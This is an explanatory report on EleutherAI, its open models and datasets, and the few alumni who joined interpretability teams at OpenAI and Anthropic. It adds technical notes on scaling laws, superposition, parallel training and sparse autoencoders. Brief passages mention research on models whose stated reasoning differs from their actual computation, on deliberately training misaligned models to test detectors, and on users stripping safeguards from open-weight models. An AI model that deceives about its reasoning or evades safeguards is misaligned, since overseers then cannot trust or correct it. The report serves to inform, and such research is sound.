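# EleutherAI alumni in the safety and interpretability teams of frontier AI labs

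## EleutherAI and the labs its volunteers joined

EleutherAI is an open research collective that trains large language models, releases them for anyone to download, and studies how they work. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord, and it became a non-profit institute in 2023. Some of its volunteers later joined alignment or interpretability teams at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and interpretability research examines a neural network's internals to learn how it computes its outputs.

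### A public copy of GPT-3

EleutherAI's founders wanted to replicate GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI unveiled in 2020. Language models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The largest GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI offered access through an online interface but did not release the weights. Stella Biderman recalled in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, her statement to a US Senate forum as executive director, that the founders thought this secrecy held back research on what such models can do, where they fail and what biases they carry.

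Size mattered to them because of a result from earlier that year. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had measured how a model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text, falls as its builders add parameters, training data or computing power. The loss fell along a smooth curve, in some cases across more than seven orders of magnitude. A formula fitted to such a curve is called a scaling law. The textbook form in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) amounts to $L = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is the model size, data or compute, $L_\infty$ is the lowest value the loss can approach, $A$ is a constant, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the loss approaches $L_\infty$ as $C$ grows.

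Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.07. Doubling $C$ then multiplies the loss above the floor by $2^{-0.07}$, or about 0.95, a reduction of roughly 5 percent. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, reduce it by about 38 percent. These returns are poor but predictable, so a lab can justify a very expensive model before building it. However, the formula is only a fit to measurements, and its slope can change from one range to another.

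EleutherAI grew out of a suggestion made as a joke on another Discord server, where people were discussing a paper that seemed to bring larger training runs within reach. Someone else then proposed the idea seriously, according to the group's first-anniversary post (EleutherAI, 2021). Leahy already had free use of Google's machine-learning chips, TPUs, through a research programme. Nobody expected to get far, but it was the height of the pandemic and "we didn't exactly have anything better to do". The members first called their server LibreAI, but soon renamed it EleutherAI, from the ancient Greek for liberty.

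### Research in open channels

Most of the early members came from outside academic machine learning. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields in *EleutherAI*, their account of how the group worked. Anyone could join the server, and anyone who took part and considered themselves a member was one. EleutherAI therefore had no membership list from which to count its alumni, and the author lists of its papers are the nearest substitute.

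A project began when someone wanted to answer a question or build a model. That person usually ran the first experiments alone, then recruited volunteers in the general channels. Once the plan was clear, the group could ask for a share of EleutherAI's donated computing power and open its own channel. Everything on the server was public by default except a few administrative channels, so a stranger could read a project's plans, bugs and failed experiments and offer to fix something. Phang and colleagues report that people with little computer science and no research experience became core contributors, or even project leaders, within weeks, but their evidence is anecdotal and they give no count.

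They also describe the arrangement's drawbacks. Unpaid volunteers lost interest or delivered late. Outsiders could take an idea from the chat and publish it first. Although the group thought hard about the risks of releasing a large model, it could not vet every conversation for potentially harmful information. Other open groups of the period kept more of their work private. BigScience worked in an invitation-only chat, and LAION did much of its research on a second, private server.

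### What the volunteers built

EleutherAI's volunteers needed text to train a model, and OpenAI had not published GPT-3's training data. Most developers relied on Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages of uneven quality. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) thought a model would learn more from a mixture of many smaller, better sources, so they built the Pile, a dataset of 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources. Filtered web pages make up 18 percent by weight, biomedical papers 14 percent and books 12 percent. The rest includes program code, court opinions, philosophy papers and the emails of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. They repeated the material they rated highest, so Wikipedia appears three times in each pass through the data.

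To test the bet, they trained models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 predecessor to GPT-3, on the Pile and on two versions of Common Crawl. The Pile model predicted text better on every component of the Pile. It had an advantage there because it had trained on the same kinds of text, but it also did better on separate language tests. The Pile's book collection came from a copy of a private file-sharing site, and copyright disputes followed. In June 2025 EleutherAI announced the Common Pile, a corpus of openly licensed text.

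EleutherAI's first language models, GPT-Neo, had 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The volunteers regarded them as practice and left them on a hard drive for months before releasing them in March 2021. The interest that followed surprised the group. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, came out later that year and performed about as well as the GPT-3 version of similar size. The group needed more hardware to train anything bigger. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, supplied graphics processors for free in return for public thanks, a promise to publish the weights and an attempt to make a smaller version that was easier to run.

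The group trained GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters, on those machines. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) released the weights, arguing in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that researchers outside a few companies needed such a model to study safety and interpretability. GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest openly available model of its kind when it was released. GPT-Neo and GPT-J had also been the largest at their release, not counting an earlier 11-billion-parameter model that performed worse than far smaller ones. GPT-NeoX-20B was still only about a ninth the size of GPT-3, which the founders had set out to copy.

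The same work produced the Evaluation Harness, software that runs a common set of standard tests on any language model, with or without a few worked examples first. Biderman told the Senate forum that shared test code matters because different papers had reported different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Black and colleagues used the Harness to compare GPT-NeoX-20B with GPT-3, and it has since become the usual tool for measuring open models.

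*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) was instead designed for studying how models develop during training. Other organisations were releasing large models by then, but researchers can learn little from a finished model about how it developed. The suite has 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One model of each size was trained on the Pile and the other on a copy without near-duplicate documents. Within each set, every model was trained on the same text in the same order. The team saved 154 snapshots of each model, ten of them from the first 512 training steps, while the next best comparable public suite offered 30. They also published software that reconstructs exactly which text a model had been trained on at any point.

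With that record, researchers can study questions they could not settle from a finished model alone. Biderman and colleagues found that a passage's position in the training data made no difference to whether models memorised it. They also retrained models with mostly feminine pronouns in the last 7 or 21 percent of the data, which reduced gender bias on a benchmark. In a third experiment, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began, about 45 percent of the way through training, to do better on questions whose key terms had appeared more often in the data. Smaller models largely showed no such link. To make the models comparable, the researchers used one design at every size, even where they expected it to hurt the small models.

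### From one alignment channel to an institute

EleutherAI's members have given two accounts of how early alignment mattered to them. The 2021 anniversary post described safety research as "always a primary motivation". *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*, written after the founders had left, describes alignment as a subject that many core members thought important but mostly discussed in a single channel while they worked on other things. Both accounts can be true, because the volunteers had safety reasons for building models and building them took up their time.

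The single channel grew into a group of channels. Members ran one reading group on a modified introductory course in AI safety and another on interpretability. Shivanshu Purohit, a machine-learning engineer who later helped to run the institute, wrote in 2021 that the server had led him to focus on AI safety for the first time. Alignment eventually became the main concern of much of the leadership, and in 2022 the founders left to work on it full time, at OpenAI and at Conjecture, a company two of them had started.

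Early in 2023 EleutherAI announced that it was becoming a non-profit research institute, funded by donations and grants. Many core members had by then taken jobs elsewhere or started their own organisations, and EleutherAI explained that most people cannot do advanced AI research on top of a forty-hour job. Biderman, Purohit and Curtis Huebner would run the institute, and Leahy would sit on its board. More than twenty regular contributors were now doing research full time. Because other groups had begun releasing large models, EleutherAI could turn to the questions it had wanted those models for, including interpretability and alignment.

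EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators, who still work mainly on the public Discord server. It reports more than 200 papers and more than 100 million downloads of its models. Its safety research concentrates on models with open weights, which anyone can download and alter. Its paper *Deep Ignorance*, for instance, describes an attempt to make such models safer by filtering their training data, because users can remove safeguards added after training. EleutherAI also runs a summer programme, started in 2025 with no budget, in which newcomers do research under a mentor.

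### The teams at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2023, OpenAI moved the researchers from its existing alignment team into the larger Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that developers align current models largely by having people judge their answers, and that people will not be able to judge systems much smarter than themselves. The team therefore planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to multiply its work. It would check its methods partly by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether its tests detected them. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and half a dozen people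 familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team had never received the promised share.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an interpretability team. Anthropic says the team's purpose is to explain how models behave and catch problems that are hard to see from outside, such as a model whose stated reasoning differs from what it is actually doing. The team began by mapping the mechanisms inside models and now increasingly applies its methods to the models Anthropic deploys. VentureBeat reported one of the team's better-known findings, that Claude's internal computations show it planning ahead when it writes poetry.

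### What interpretability researchers look at

A language model converts each word or word fragment of its input into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers transforms into a prediction. The intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which are fixed after training. A layer with 512 neurons, for example, produces 512 activations for each word fragment. Researchers can record these and look for the inputs that make a particular neuron respond strongly.

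A neuron usually stands for more than one thing. In one small language model that Anthropic's researchers examined, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so a researcher could learn very little from its strong activations.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. On this view, a concept, or feature, corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. In two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles, and so entirely separate, but a space with many dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles.

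"Toy Models of Superposition" opens with an example of a network that has to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the trained network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully on, each of its neighbours appears to be on at a strength of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees). The network can filter out this interference with a threshold, provided that the features rarely occur together. If several are on at once, the false signals add up and the threshold no longer works.

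Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how far this applies beyond toy networks. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* later provided evidence from a real, though small, language model, decomposing a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, with separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

A circuit is the small part of a network that carries out one behaviour. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) shows that the combined output of several attention heads in GPT-2 Small, the components that bring information from earlier words to the current one, roughly summarises the surrounding text. Neurons in the first layer respond to that summary, and one of them distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The heads and this neuron form a circuit, and researchers can trace its computation from the text to the neuron's response.

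## Who moved, and what counts as moving

Looking back on 2022, EleutherAI described an "exodus" of its former leaders to new employers. Connor Leahy and Sid Black started Conjecture, Leo Gao joined OpenAI, and most of the volunteers who knew how to build image generators went to Stability AI, which let them keep releasing their work openly. Only a few of these departures involved the safety teams of frontier labs, and the exact number depends on who is counted.

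### Three tests

A contributor counts as having moved if they did credited work at EleutherAI and later took a job at a frontier lab, where they worked on alignment, interpretability or safety.

A person has credited work if they are a named author on an EleutherAI paper, model or piece of software, or if a paper lists EleutherAI as their affiliation. This is a strict definition for a group that anyone could join. According to Phang and colleagues, many members came only for the conversation and never took part in a project. Some of them may have learned a great deal that way, but including them would mean counting anyone who had ever posted a message on the server as an alumnus.

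Requiring a job at a frontier lab excludes start-ups, universities and open groups such as BigScience. It also excludes Stability AI, which may have been the most common destination in 2022, because it specialised in image generation and did not compete to build the most capable general models.

The hardest thing to establish is what contributors worked on after joining a lab. Labs rarely publish who is on which team, and alignment work is hard to separate from product work because the methods that make a chatbot follow its developers' intentions also make it a better product. A contributor therefore counts only if a paper or job description connects their work at the lab with alignment, interpretability or safety. This rule will leave out some people who did such work.

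### The moves to OpenAI and Anthropic

Leo Gao is the clearest case. He is one of EleutherAI's three founders, the first author of both the Pile and the Evaluation Harness, and a co-author of GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX-20B. EleutherAI dates his move to OpenAI to between April and July 2022 and says he went "to continue his work on his alignment research agenda".

Gao kept contributing to alignment discussions on EleutherAI's server, and when Phang and colleagues described the group's methods later in 2022, they still listed EleutherAI as his affiliation. Leaving EleutherAI is often a matter of degree, because the group makes little distinction on its server between employees, volunteers and researchers from other institutions.

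Gao went on to lead interpretability research at OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most of the weights are zero, to make their circuits easier to follow. Gao set the project's direction and led it under two successive managers. He is the corresponding author on OpenAI's copy of the paper, with a company address. The latest public evidence of where he works is a set of comments from late 2025, in which he wrote, as leogao, that his views did not necessarily represent "the openai interpretability team as a whole". He probably still worked at OpenAI in December 2026, but he could have left in the year after those comments.

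Ben Wang made the same move at about the same time, but he does not count because no public source connects his job at OpenAI with safety. He built GPT-J with Aran Komatsuzaki and co-authored GPT-NeoX-20B and the Evaluation Harness, then joined OpenAI, in EleutherAI's words, "to work on language model research". His case suggests that OpenAI wanted people from EleutherAI for their skill in building models as well as their interest in alignment.

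Jason Phang's case is less clear. He was an author of the Pile, the Evaluation Harness and GPT-NeoX-20B. In his biography on Underline's *Jason Phang*, a page of his conference talks, he called himself a research lead at EleutherAI while he was a doctoral student at New York University. LLMpeople's *Jason Phang*, an entry in an unofficial directory last reviewed in March 2026, lists him as a research scientist at OpenAI who works on post-training, reasoning and evaluation. Post-training adjusts how an already trained model behaves, so it overlaps with alignment. The directory also links him to the system card for OpenAI's o1 model. Labs report safety tests in system cards, but each card covers a whole model, so the link does not show that he worked on those tests. On this evidence, he moved to a frontier lab but did not join its safety research.

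Hoagy Cunningham presents the opposite difficulty, because the later work fits but the connection to EleutherAI is thinner. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) lists two affiliations for Cunningham: EleutherAI and MATS, a mentorship programme for new alignment researchers. A year later Cunningham was one of 22 authors on a paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work. The reference list of *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) gives the names. Authorship does not prove employment, though a job on the team is the natural explanation.

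Cunningham could count as an alumnus of either EleutherAI or MATS. CoreWeave provided the computing power through EleutherAI, and the researchers studied EleutherAI's Pythia models and trained their autoencoders on text from its dataset, the Pile. Biderman, Gao and Curtis Huebner commented on drafts. Gao was by then at OpenAI, where he had just co-written a paper with Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike and others on using language models to explain neurons.

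However, anyone could download Pythia and the Pile, so Cunningham could have used them without any tie to the group. Cunningham and colleagues wrote in their acknowledgements that the MATS programme had "greatly helped" Cunningham, and they thanked EleutherAI's people only for discussion and feedback. MATS alone might have led to the same job. Cunningham still passes all three tests, because they require credited work at EleutherAI, not training by EleutherAI. The case is good evidence that someone went from an EleutherAI project to Anthropic, but weak evidence that EleutherAI was the reason.

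| Person | Credited EleutherAI work | Later employer and work | Tests met | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Gao | Co-founder; the Pile, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX-20B, Evaluation Harness | OpenAI from 2022; interpretability as of late 2025 | All three | EleutherAI; Gao and colleagues |
| Hoagy Cunningham | 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders, with MATS as a second affiliation | Anthropic by 2024, judging by authorship; interpretability | All three | Cunningham and colleagues; *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* |
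| Ben Wang | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, Evaluation Harness | OpenAI from 2022; language-model research | Credited work and frontier lab | EleutherAI; Phang and colleagues |
| Jason Phang | The Pile, GPT-NeoX-20B, Evaluation Harness | OpenAI as of March 2026; post-training, reasoning and evaluation | Credited work and frontier lab | Phang and colleagues; LLMpeople |

Two people moved to safety or interpretability teams at frontier labs, or one if Cunningham is counted under MATS rather than EleutherAI. Two more went to OpenAI for other work. Nobody on the roster went to Google DeepMind.

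### What the count can miss

GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 17 authors as Phang and colleagues cite it, gives some sense of proportion. Gao, Wang and Phang went to OpenAI. Leahy and Black founded Conjecture. Stella Biderman and Quentin Anthony were still on EleutherAI's *Staff* page in December 2026, Biderman as executive director and Anthony as head of high-performance computing. Some of the other ten may well work at frontier labs, so one safety researcher in seventeen is a minimum rather than an estimate.

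EleutherAI's own retrospective suggests a larger number. EleutherAI wrote that "many of our alignment researchers" had left to work on alignment at Conjecture and OpenAI, but it named only Gao in connection with alignment at OpenAI. "Many" may be a loose word for a handful of people in a small group, most of whom went to Conjecture, or the retrospective may have left out others who joined OpenAI.

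Much of the group's activity also took place under handles, and the same retrospective quotes several members by nickname alone. If one of them later took a lab job under a legal name, there may be no public record connecting the two names. This report doesn't count such people, because guessing at the match would expose people who chose not to be identified.

The evidence from the labs has a similar gap. Authorship is the easiest sign of a safety job to find, so people who publish are easier to count than people who test models before release or monitor them afterwards. Staff pages list who works somewhere now, but not where former staff went. Personal websites and directories go out of date, and the public record for Wang is one line about his joining OpenAI.

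Nearly all these errors make the count too low. The exception is Cunningham, whose job at Anthropic is inferred from a list of authors. Finding five more cases would make EleutherAI look like a far more important source of safety researchers, so the present figure is a poor basis for calculating rates. Two cases are also too few to separate what EleutherAI taught people from what they were like already.

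### Why people left in 2022

Leahy said he left because of alignment. Conjecture officially opened in March 2022, but Leahy did not announce that he and Black were formally stepping down until EleutherAI set out its plans for the non-profit institute. In a farewell that EleutherAI published with those plans, he wrote that the alignment problem was "still far from being solved" and that he was "needed elsewhere". He credited EleutherAI with the skills and friendships that made his next step possible. Leahy has since turned to public warnings about extinction from AI, and Wikiwand's *Connor Leahy*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry, also connects him with the campaign group ControlAI.

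Leahy also wanted powers that an open volunteer group could not give him. EleutherAI joked that he had founded a company so that he could legally force employees to cover the walls with pictures of geese "(and to not share infohazards!)". The geese were a running joke on the server, but volunteers in its open channels really were under no contract to keep infohazards (information that could do harm if it spread) to themselves.

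Others with the same worry about AI reached the opposite conclusion. Nora Belrose thought too many people concerned with alignment regarded open models and open publication as harmful. She disagreed "pretty strongly" and valued EleutherAI as the most transparent organisation working on the problem. She was its head of interpretability in December 2026. Concern about alignment therefore cannot by itself explain why people went to closed labs. It also mattered whether they thought openness made AI more or less dangerous.

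Money and organisation were the other main complaints. Leahy found that he could not get people to do boring work without paying them. Biderman came to the same view of the group's disorder a little later. EleutherAI said it struggled to keep people because it was teaching them skills "that pay hundreds of thousands of dollars per year" and then asking them to work for nothing. A volunteer who had helped to train GPT-NeoX-20B could do similar work elsewhere for a salary.

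EleutherAI's server went quiet after the release of GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. EleutherAI called this period an "identity crisis" and dated it from April to July, and members sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI was over. Departures were the main cause. People joined projects elsewhere because they wanted to be where the research was happening, which left less to do on the server and gave others a reason to go. Biderman herself became heavily involved in BigScience. The lull cannot explain why Leahy and Black left, since Conjecture had opened before it began, but it may help explain why people with no strong wish to leave drifted away after them.

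EleutherAI's original purpose was also fading. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B had slipped from first place to a tie for sixth among freely available language models, and the top model was the size of GPT-3. EleutherAI does not list this among its reasons for the exodus, but volunteers who had joined to give the public a model like GPT-3 had less reason to stay once someone else had done it.

These explanations come mostly from the people who remained. When they published the first explanation, they were turning EleutherAI into an institute with paid staff and inviting donations, so they had an interest in presenting unpaid work as the central problem. Leahy's statement is the only long one from someone who left. The only stated motive for Gao is the phrase about his research agenda, and Wang has none, so saying that either went for the salary would be a guess.

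Biderman stayed despite these pressures. She had offers from companies that build language models, but she thought it would be wrong for her to stop working on open-source AI, so she spent the summer of 2022 planning the institute. She moved her interpretability project, which became Pythia, into a public channel and persuaded Komatsuzaki and Katherine Crowson to run projects on the server too. She also helped current and former contributors find funding so that they could treat EleutherAI as a part-time job.

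## Large-scale training as a skill

The most marketable skill that EleutherAI's volunteers learned was probably large-scale training, the engineering needed to train a model too big for one processor. Engineers have to split the model across many processors, keep them all supplied with data, and keep the model's numbers within the range the hardware can represent. They also have to save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't wipe out weeks of work. They need to find bugs that damage the model without stopping the run, and to test the finished model fairly.

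Interpretability teams also pay for this skill. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Interpretability* lists a salary of $315,000 to $560,000 a year, and applicants need no research experience.

### Learning on GPT-NeoX-20B

The volunteers had practised on smaller models. For GPT-Neo they used Mesh TensorFlow, a library for splitting a model across Google's chips, and hated it. EleutherAI recalled a crash that stopped when someone moved one import to the top of the program. Ben Wang then wrote a simpler codebase, Mesh Transformer JAX, which the group used to train GPT-J.

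GPT-NeoX-20B was a bigger problem because its 20 billion parameters take up 80 GB at four bytes each. The optimiser, which adjusts the parameters at each step, also keeps two running averages for every parameter, bringing the total to about 240 GB. Black and colleagues had 96 Nvidia processors with 40 GB of memory each, in twelve servers of eight.

They split the model in two ways. Tensor parallelism divides the table of weights inside a layer, so that two processors each do half of the multiplication and then combine their results. Pipeline parallelism divides the model between layers, like an assembly line, with the 44 layers split into four stages of about 11 each. Together, the two methods spread one complete copy of the model across the eight processors in a server. The twelve servers processed different text and combined the weight changes they computed, which is called data parallelism.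 Tensor and pipeline parallelism need the most communication, so the team kept both inside a server and used the network between servers only to combine the weight changes.

Each copy of the model processed four passages of 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments) at a time, and did so 32 times before each weight update. With 12 copies, one update used 1,536 passages, or about 3.15 million tokens. Each processor sustained 117 trillion calculations a second, a little over a third of Nvidia's advertised peak for this kind of arithmetic.

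CoreWeave's new cluster used InfiniBand, a high-speed network that the volunteers had not worked with before, and the first results were poor. They spent two weeks on trial and error, rebuilding the software environment and running small speed tests, before they were happy with the results.

The volunteers then started the run without planning where to store the checkpoints. Most teams delete old checkpoints, but EleutherAI wanted to keep them all for research. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up roughly 40 GB per checkpoint, so saving one every thousand steps for 150,000 steps requires about 6 TB, which was more than their storage could hold. The volunteers decided it was safest to leave the run alone and move files by hand to slower storage. EleutherAI admitted that they forgot to do this "more than once", and the run crashed each time.

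Bugs that don't crash a training run are harder to notice. Wang had found that a model trains about 15 percent faster if two parts of each layer run side by side instead of one after the other, because the processors need to exchange results less often. GPT-NeoX-20B copied this design from GPT-J, where both parts shared one normalisation step, which rescales the numbers passing through the layer. The new code mistakenly gave each part its own, and nobody noticed until the run was too far along to restart. Small experiments later showed no difference in performance.

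Black and colleagues' paper also contains an error in the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. The value in the body is a tenth of the one in the configuration file printed in the appendix. The file is almost certainly right, because its learning rate falls to a tenth of its starting value, as the paper describes. Anyone who used the value in the body would have trained a much worse model.

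The team also had to decide when to stop training. The usual practice was to train on a dataset only once, and they had planned to finish at the end of 2021. But the loss was still falling when they reached the end of the Pile, so they began a second pass. The loss kept falling, with no sign that the model was merely memorising, and they stopped in late January 2022.

### Measuring the finished model

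Tensor and pipeline parallelism had split GPT-NeoX-20B into shards, and a bug in the code that merged them made the merged model perform worse than the sharded one. EleutherAI therefore announced that the model did worse than FairSeq 13B, a smaller public model from Meta, on standard language tests such as LAMBADA and HellaSwag. The paper used the undamaged model, but a year later EleutherAI was still getting questions from people who thought the results were disappointing.

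EleutherAI's retrospective overstates the bug's effect by attributing the whole shortfall to it. Black and colleagues found that the undamaged model still scored four standard deviations below FairSeq 13B on HellaSwag, and they could not explain why. The model did better on LAMBADA, and across 32 comparisons it won 22, lost four and tied six.

Even without a bug, the scoring method could change results a lot. MMLU is a test of multiple-choice questions in academic subjects, with answers labelled A to D. The recommended method measures the probability the model gives to the correct letter. EleutherAI tried measuring the probability of the answer's text instead, for example "Branch of the thyrocervical trunk" rather than "C". Scores rose about as much as they did from scaling a model from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters.

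The team made many design choices to help the model write code, but never ran the coding benchmarks because it had underestimated their cost and difficulty. Some EleutherAI researchers later specialized in testing models. In July 2024, Hailey Schoelkopf, who shared first authorship of the Pythia paper with Biderman, gave a tutorial at a major machine-learning conference on the challenges of evaluating language models.

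### Keeping the numbers stable

Engineers do much of their training in 16-bit arithmetic to save memory and time. The older format, fp16, cannot represent a number above 65,504, and it rounds very small numbers to zero. Gradients, which determine the direction the optimiser moves each weight, are often very small. Engineers usually multiply the loss by a large factor before calculating the gradients, then divide the gradients by the same factor. Training of GPT-NeoX-20B started with a factor of 4,096.

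Biderman and colleagues trained the Pythia models with the GPT-NeoX code. Late in training, one model with about a billion parameters had a sudden jump in loss that they could not get past. According to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, they trained that model in bf16 instead of fp16. Both formats use 16 bits, but bf16 has a far wider range and somewhat less precision.

At least some of the volunteers learned these skills at EleutherAI. Eric Hallahan, an undergraduate, described himself in 2021 as "a lurker" who had stayed around because it could not hurt. Within about five months he was helping with the early development of GPT-NeoX, and Black and colleagues later credited him with part of its training infrastructure.

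### The same problems in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that interpretability researchers train to rebuild a model's activations using only a few of its many units, called latents. In an earlier version of its *Research Engineer, Interpretability* job advertisement, Anthropic wrote that SAEs had turned superposition from an open research question into "primarily an engineering challenge". In the later advertisement, it described training them as work that "looks a lot like model pretraining", the main training run of a language model. Anthropic added that engineering had become a bottleneck.

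Some arithmetic shows why. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on the activations of GPT-4. If that figure is a power of two, like other sizes in the paper, the exact number is 16,777,216. An SAE has an encoder, which turns activations into latents, and a decoder, which turns them back. Each is a table with one row or column per latent and one entry for every activation, so the number of parameters is about $2nd$, where $n$ is the number of latents and $d$ is the model's width, the number of activations per token. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's width. Assume that it is 4,096:

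$$2 \times 16{,}777{,}216 \times 4{,}096 \approx 137 \text{ billion}$$

At the assumed width, the SAE has roughly seven times as many parameters as GPT-NeoX-20B, and its weights take up about 550 GB at four bytes per parameter. The Adam optimiser also stores two running averages for each parameter, and the team kept a smoothed copy of the weights, which brings the total to about 2.2 TB. Doubling the assumed width would double all these figures. GPT-2 Small has a known width of 768, so an SAE with 2 million latents on that model has about 3.2 billion parameters, and its 13 GB of weights would fit on a single processor.

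Gao and colleagues used tensor parallelism for the large SAE, as EleutherAI had for GPT-NeoX-20B, but split the model into 512 pieces instead of two. Pipeline parallelism was no use because an SAE has only two layers to divide among processors. They also ruled out fully sharded data parallelism, in which each processor stores a slice of every layer and fetches the rest of a layer just before using it. This saves much less memory in an SAE than in a model with dozens of layers, because a single SAE layer is half the model.

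Splitting the latents across processors creates a problem that GPT-NeoX-20B did not have. OpenAI's SAE keeps only the $k$ strongest latents for each token and sets the others to zero. Suppose that $k$ is three and the latents are split across two processors. One computes strengths of 9, 4 and 2, and the other computes 8, 7 and 1. The three strongest are 9, 8 and 7, but neither processor can determine that alone. Every processor therefore has to send its candidates to all the others, in an operation called an allgather. To limit the traffic among 512 pieces, the team capped what each could send, using a "capacity factor" of 2, which normally means twice the number each would send if the $k$ strongest latents were spread evenly across the pieces. The cap could occasionally discard a latent that belonged among the $k$ strongest.

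Another saving comes from skipping multiplications by zero. At the assumed width, encoding one token takes about 69 billion multiplications, because the encoder has to calculate every latent to find the strongest. The decoder uses only the strongest, so with 128 active latents it can run with about 524,000 multiplications. Gao and colleagues wrote special kernels, small programs that run a single operation on the processor, to skip the unnecessary multiplications in both the forward and backward passes. A simple implementation does six full-size multiplications per step and theirs does only the first, so the theoretical limit is a sixfold speed-up. They estimated that a version without any of their improvements could be ten times slower at the largest scale.

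OpenAI's team also used much larger batches, mostly 131,072 tokens per weight update, where earlier SAE researchers typically used 2,048 or 4,096. This reduces the communication time per token but takes more memory. Each of the 512 pieces has 32,768 latents, and if a piece handles the whole batch at once, storing a strength for every latent and every token takes about 17 GB at four bytes each. The piece's share of the weights takes only about 1 GB.

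The Adam optimizer divides each weight's average gradient by a measure of the gradient's typical size plus epsilon, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. GPT-NeoX-20B used an epsilon of $10^{-8}$, but the SAE's gradients could be much smaller than that. For a steady gradient of $10^{-9}$, the adjustment would be only 9 percent of its proper size. Gao and colleagues therefore reduced epsilon to $6.25 \times 10^{-10}$ in many experiments, which raises the figure to 62 percent, and went lower still in some of the largest runs. They also had to cap the size of the gradients on GPT-4, though not on GPT-2 Small. Very occasionally part of the loss came out as "not a number", and the code replaced it with zero so that the run could continue.

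Supplying the training data was harder than for a language model. A token takes about two bytes as text, but its activations take 8,192 bytes at the assumed width, even in a 16-bit format. The 40 billion tokens that OpenAI used would take up about 80 GB as text and 330 TB as activations. The job in Anthropic's advertisement includes shuffling petabytes of data.

### Where Gao's skill came from

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" credits Leo Gao with the SAE's training code, the basic infrastructure for the GPT-4 experiments, and the systems work, including "kernels, parallelism, numerics, data processing". The GPT-NeoX-20B team had done very similar work two years earlier, and Gao was a co-author of its paper. He may have learned these skills there, but the similarity doesn't establish that he did.

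Gao's credits at EleutherAI make this less certain. Black and colleagues list five people for GPT-NeoX-20B's training infrastructure: Black, Biderman, Hallahan, Quentin Anthony and Samuel Weinbach. They list Gao under evaluation, the tokeniser (which splits text into tokens) and the discussion of alignment. The Pile paper credits him with the main code and the processing of the final dataset, but says he only "contributed to" the code for training models, which Black and Connor Leahy wrote. This is good evidence that he practised data processing and measurement at EleutherAI, but weaker evidence that he practised parallelism. However, credits can understate what someone learned, and Gao also co-wrote GPT-Neo and could follow all the debugging on the server.

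Gao had also spent about two years at OpenAI, which had trained GPT-4, and could have learned from colleagues there. Rajan Troll advised the SAE project on systems, scaling and optimisation. Henk Tillman worked on the infrastructure for collecting activations, and Manas Joglekar improved an early version of the code that loaded them. The basic method of tensor parallelism came from Megatron, which Nvidia researchers published in 2019. EleutherAI had built its GPT-NeoX code on Megatron, so the resemblance between GPT-NeoX and the SAE project may come from this public source. EleutherAI's language models did not need the allgather or the sparse kernels.

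In 2024 Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million latents without EleutherAI's engineers. None of the 22 authors had been an author of GPT-NeoX-20B. Hoagy Cunningham was one of the 22, but colleagues wrote the parallel training code and the activation pipeline. Cunningham helped fix failing tests and tidy the code, but mainly worked on where to apply the SAE and what its features meant.

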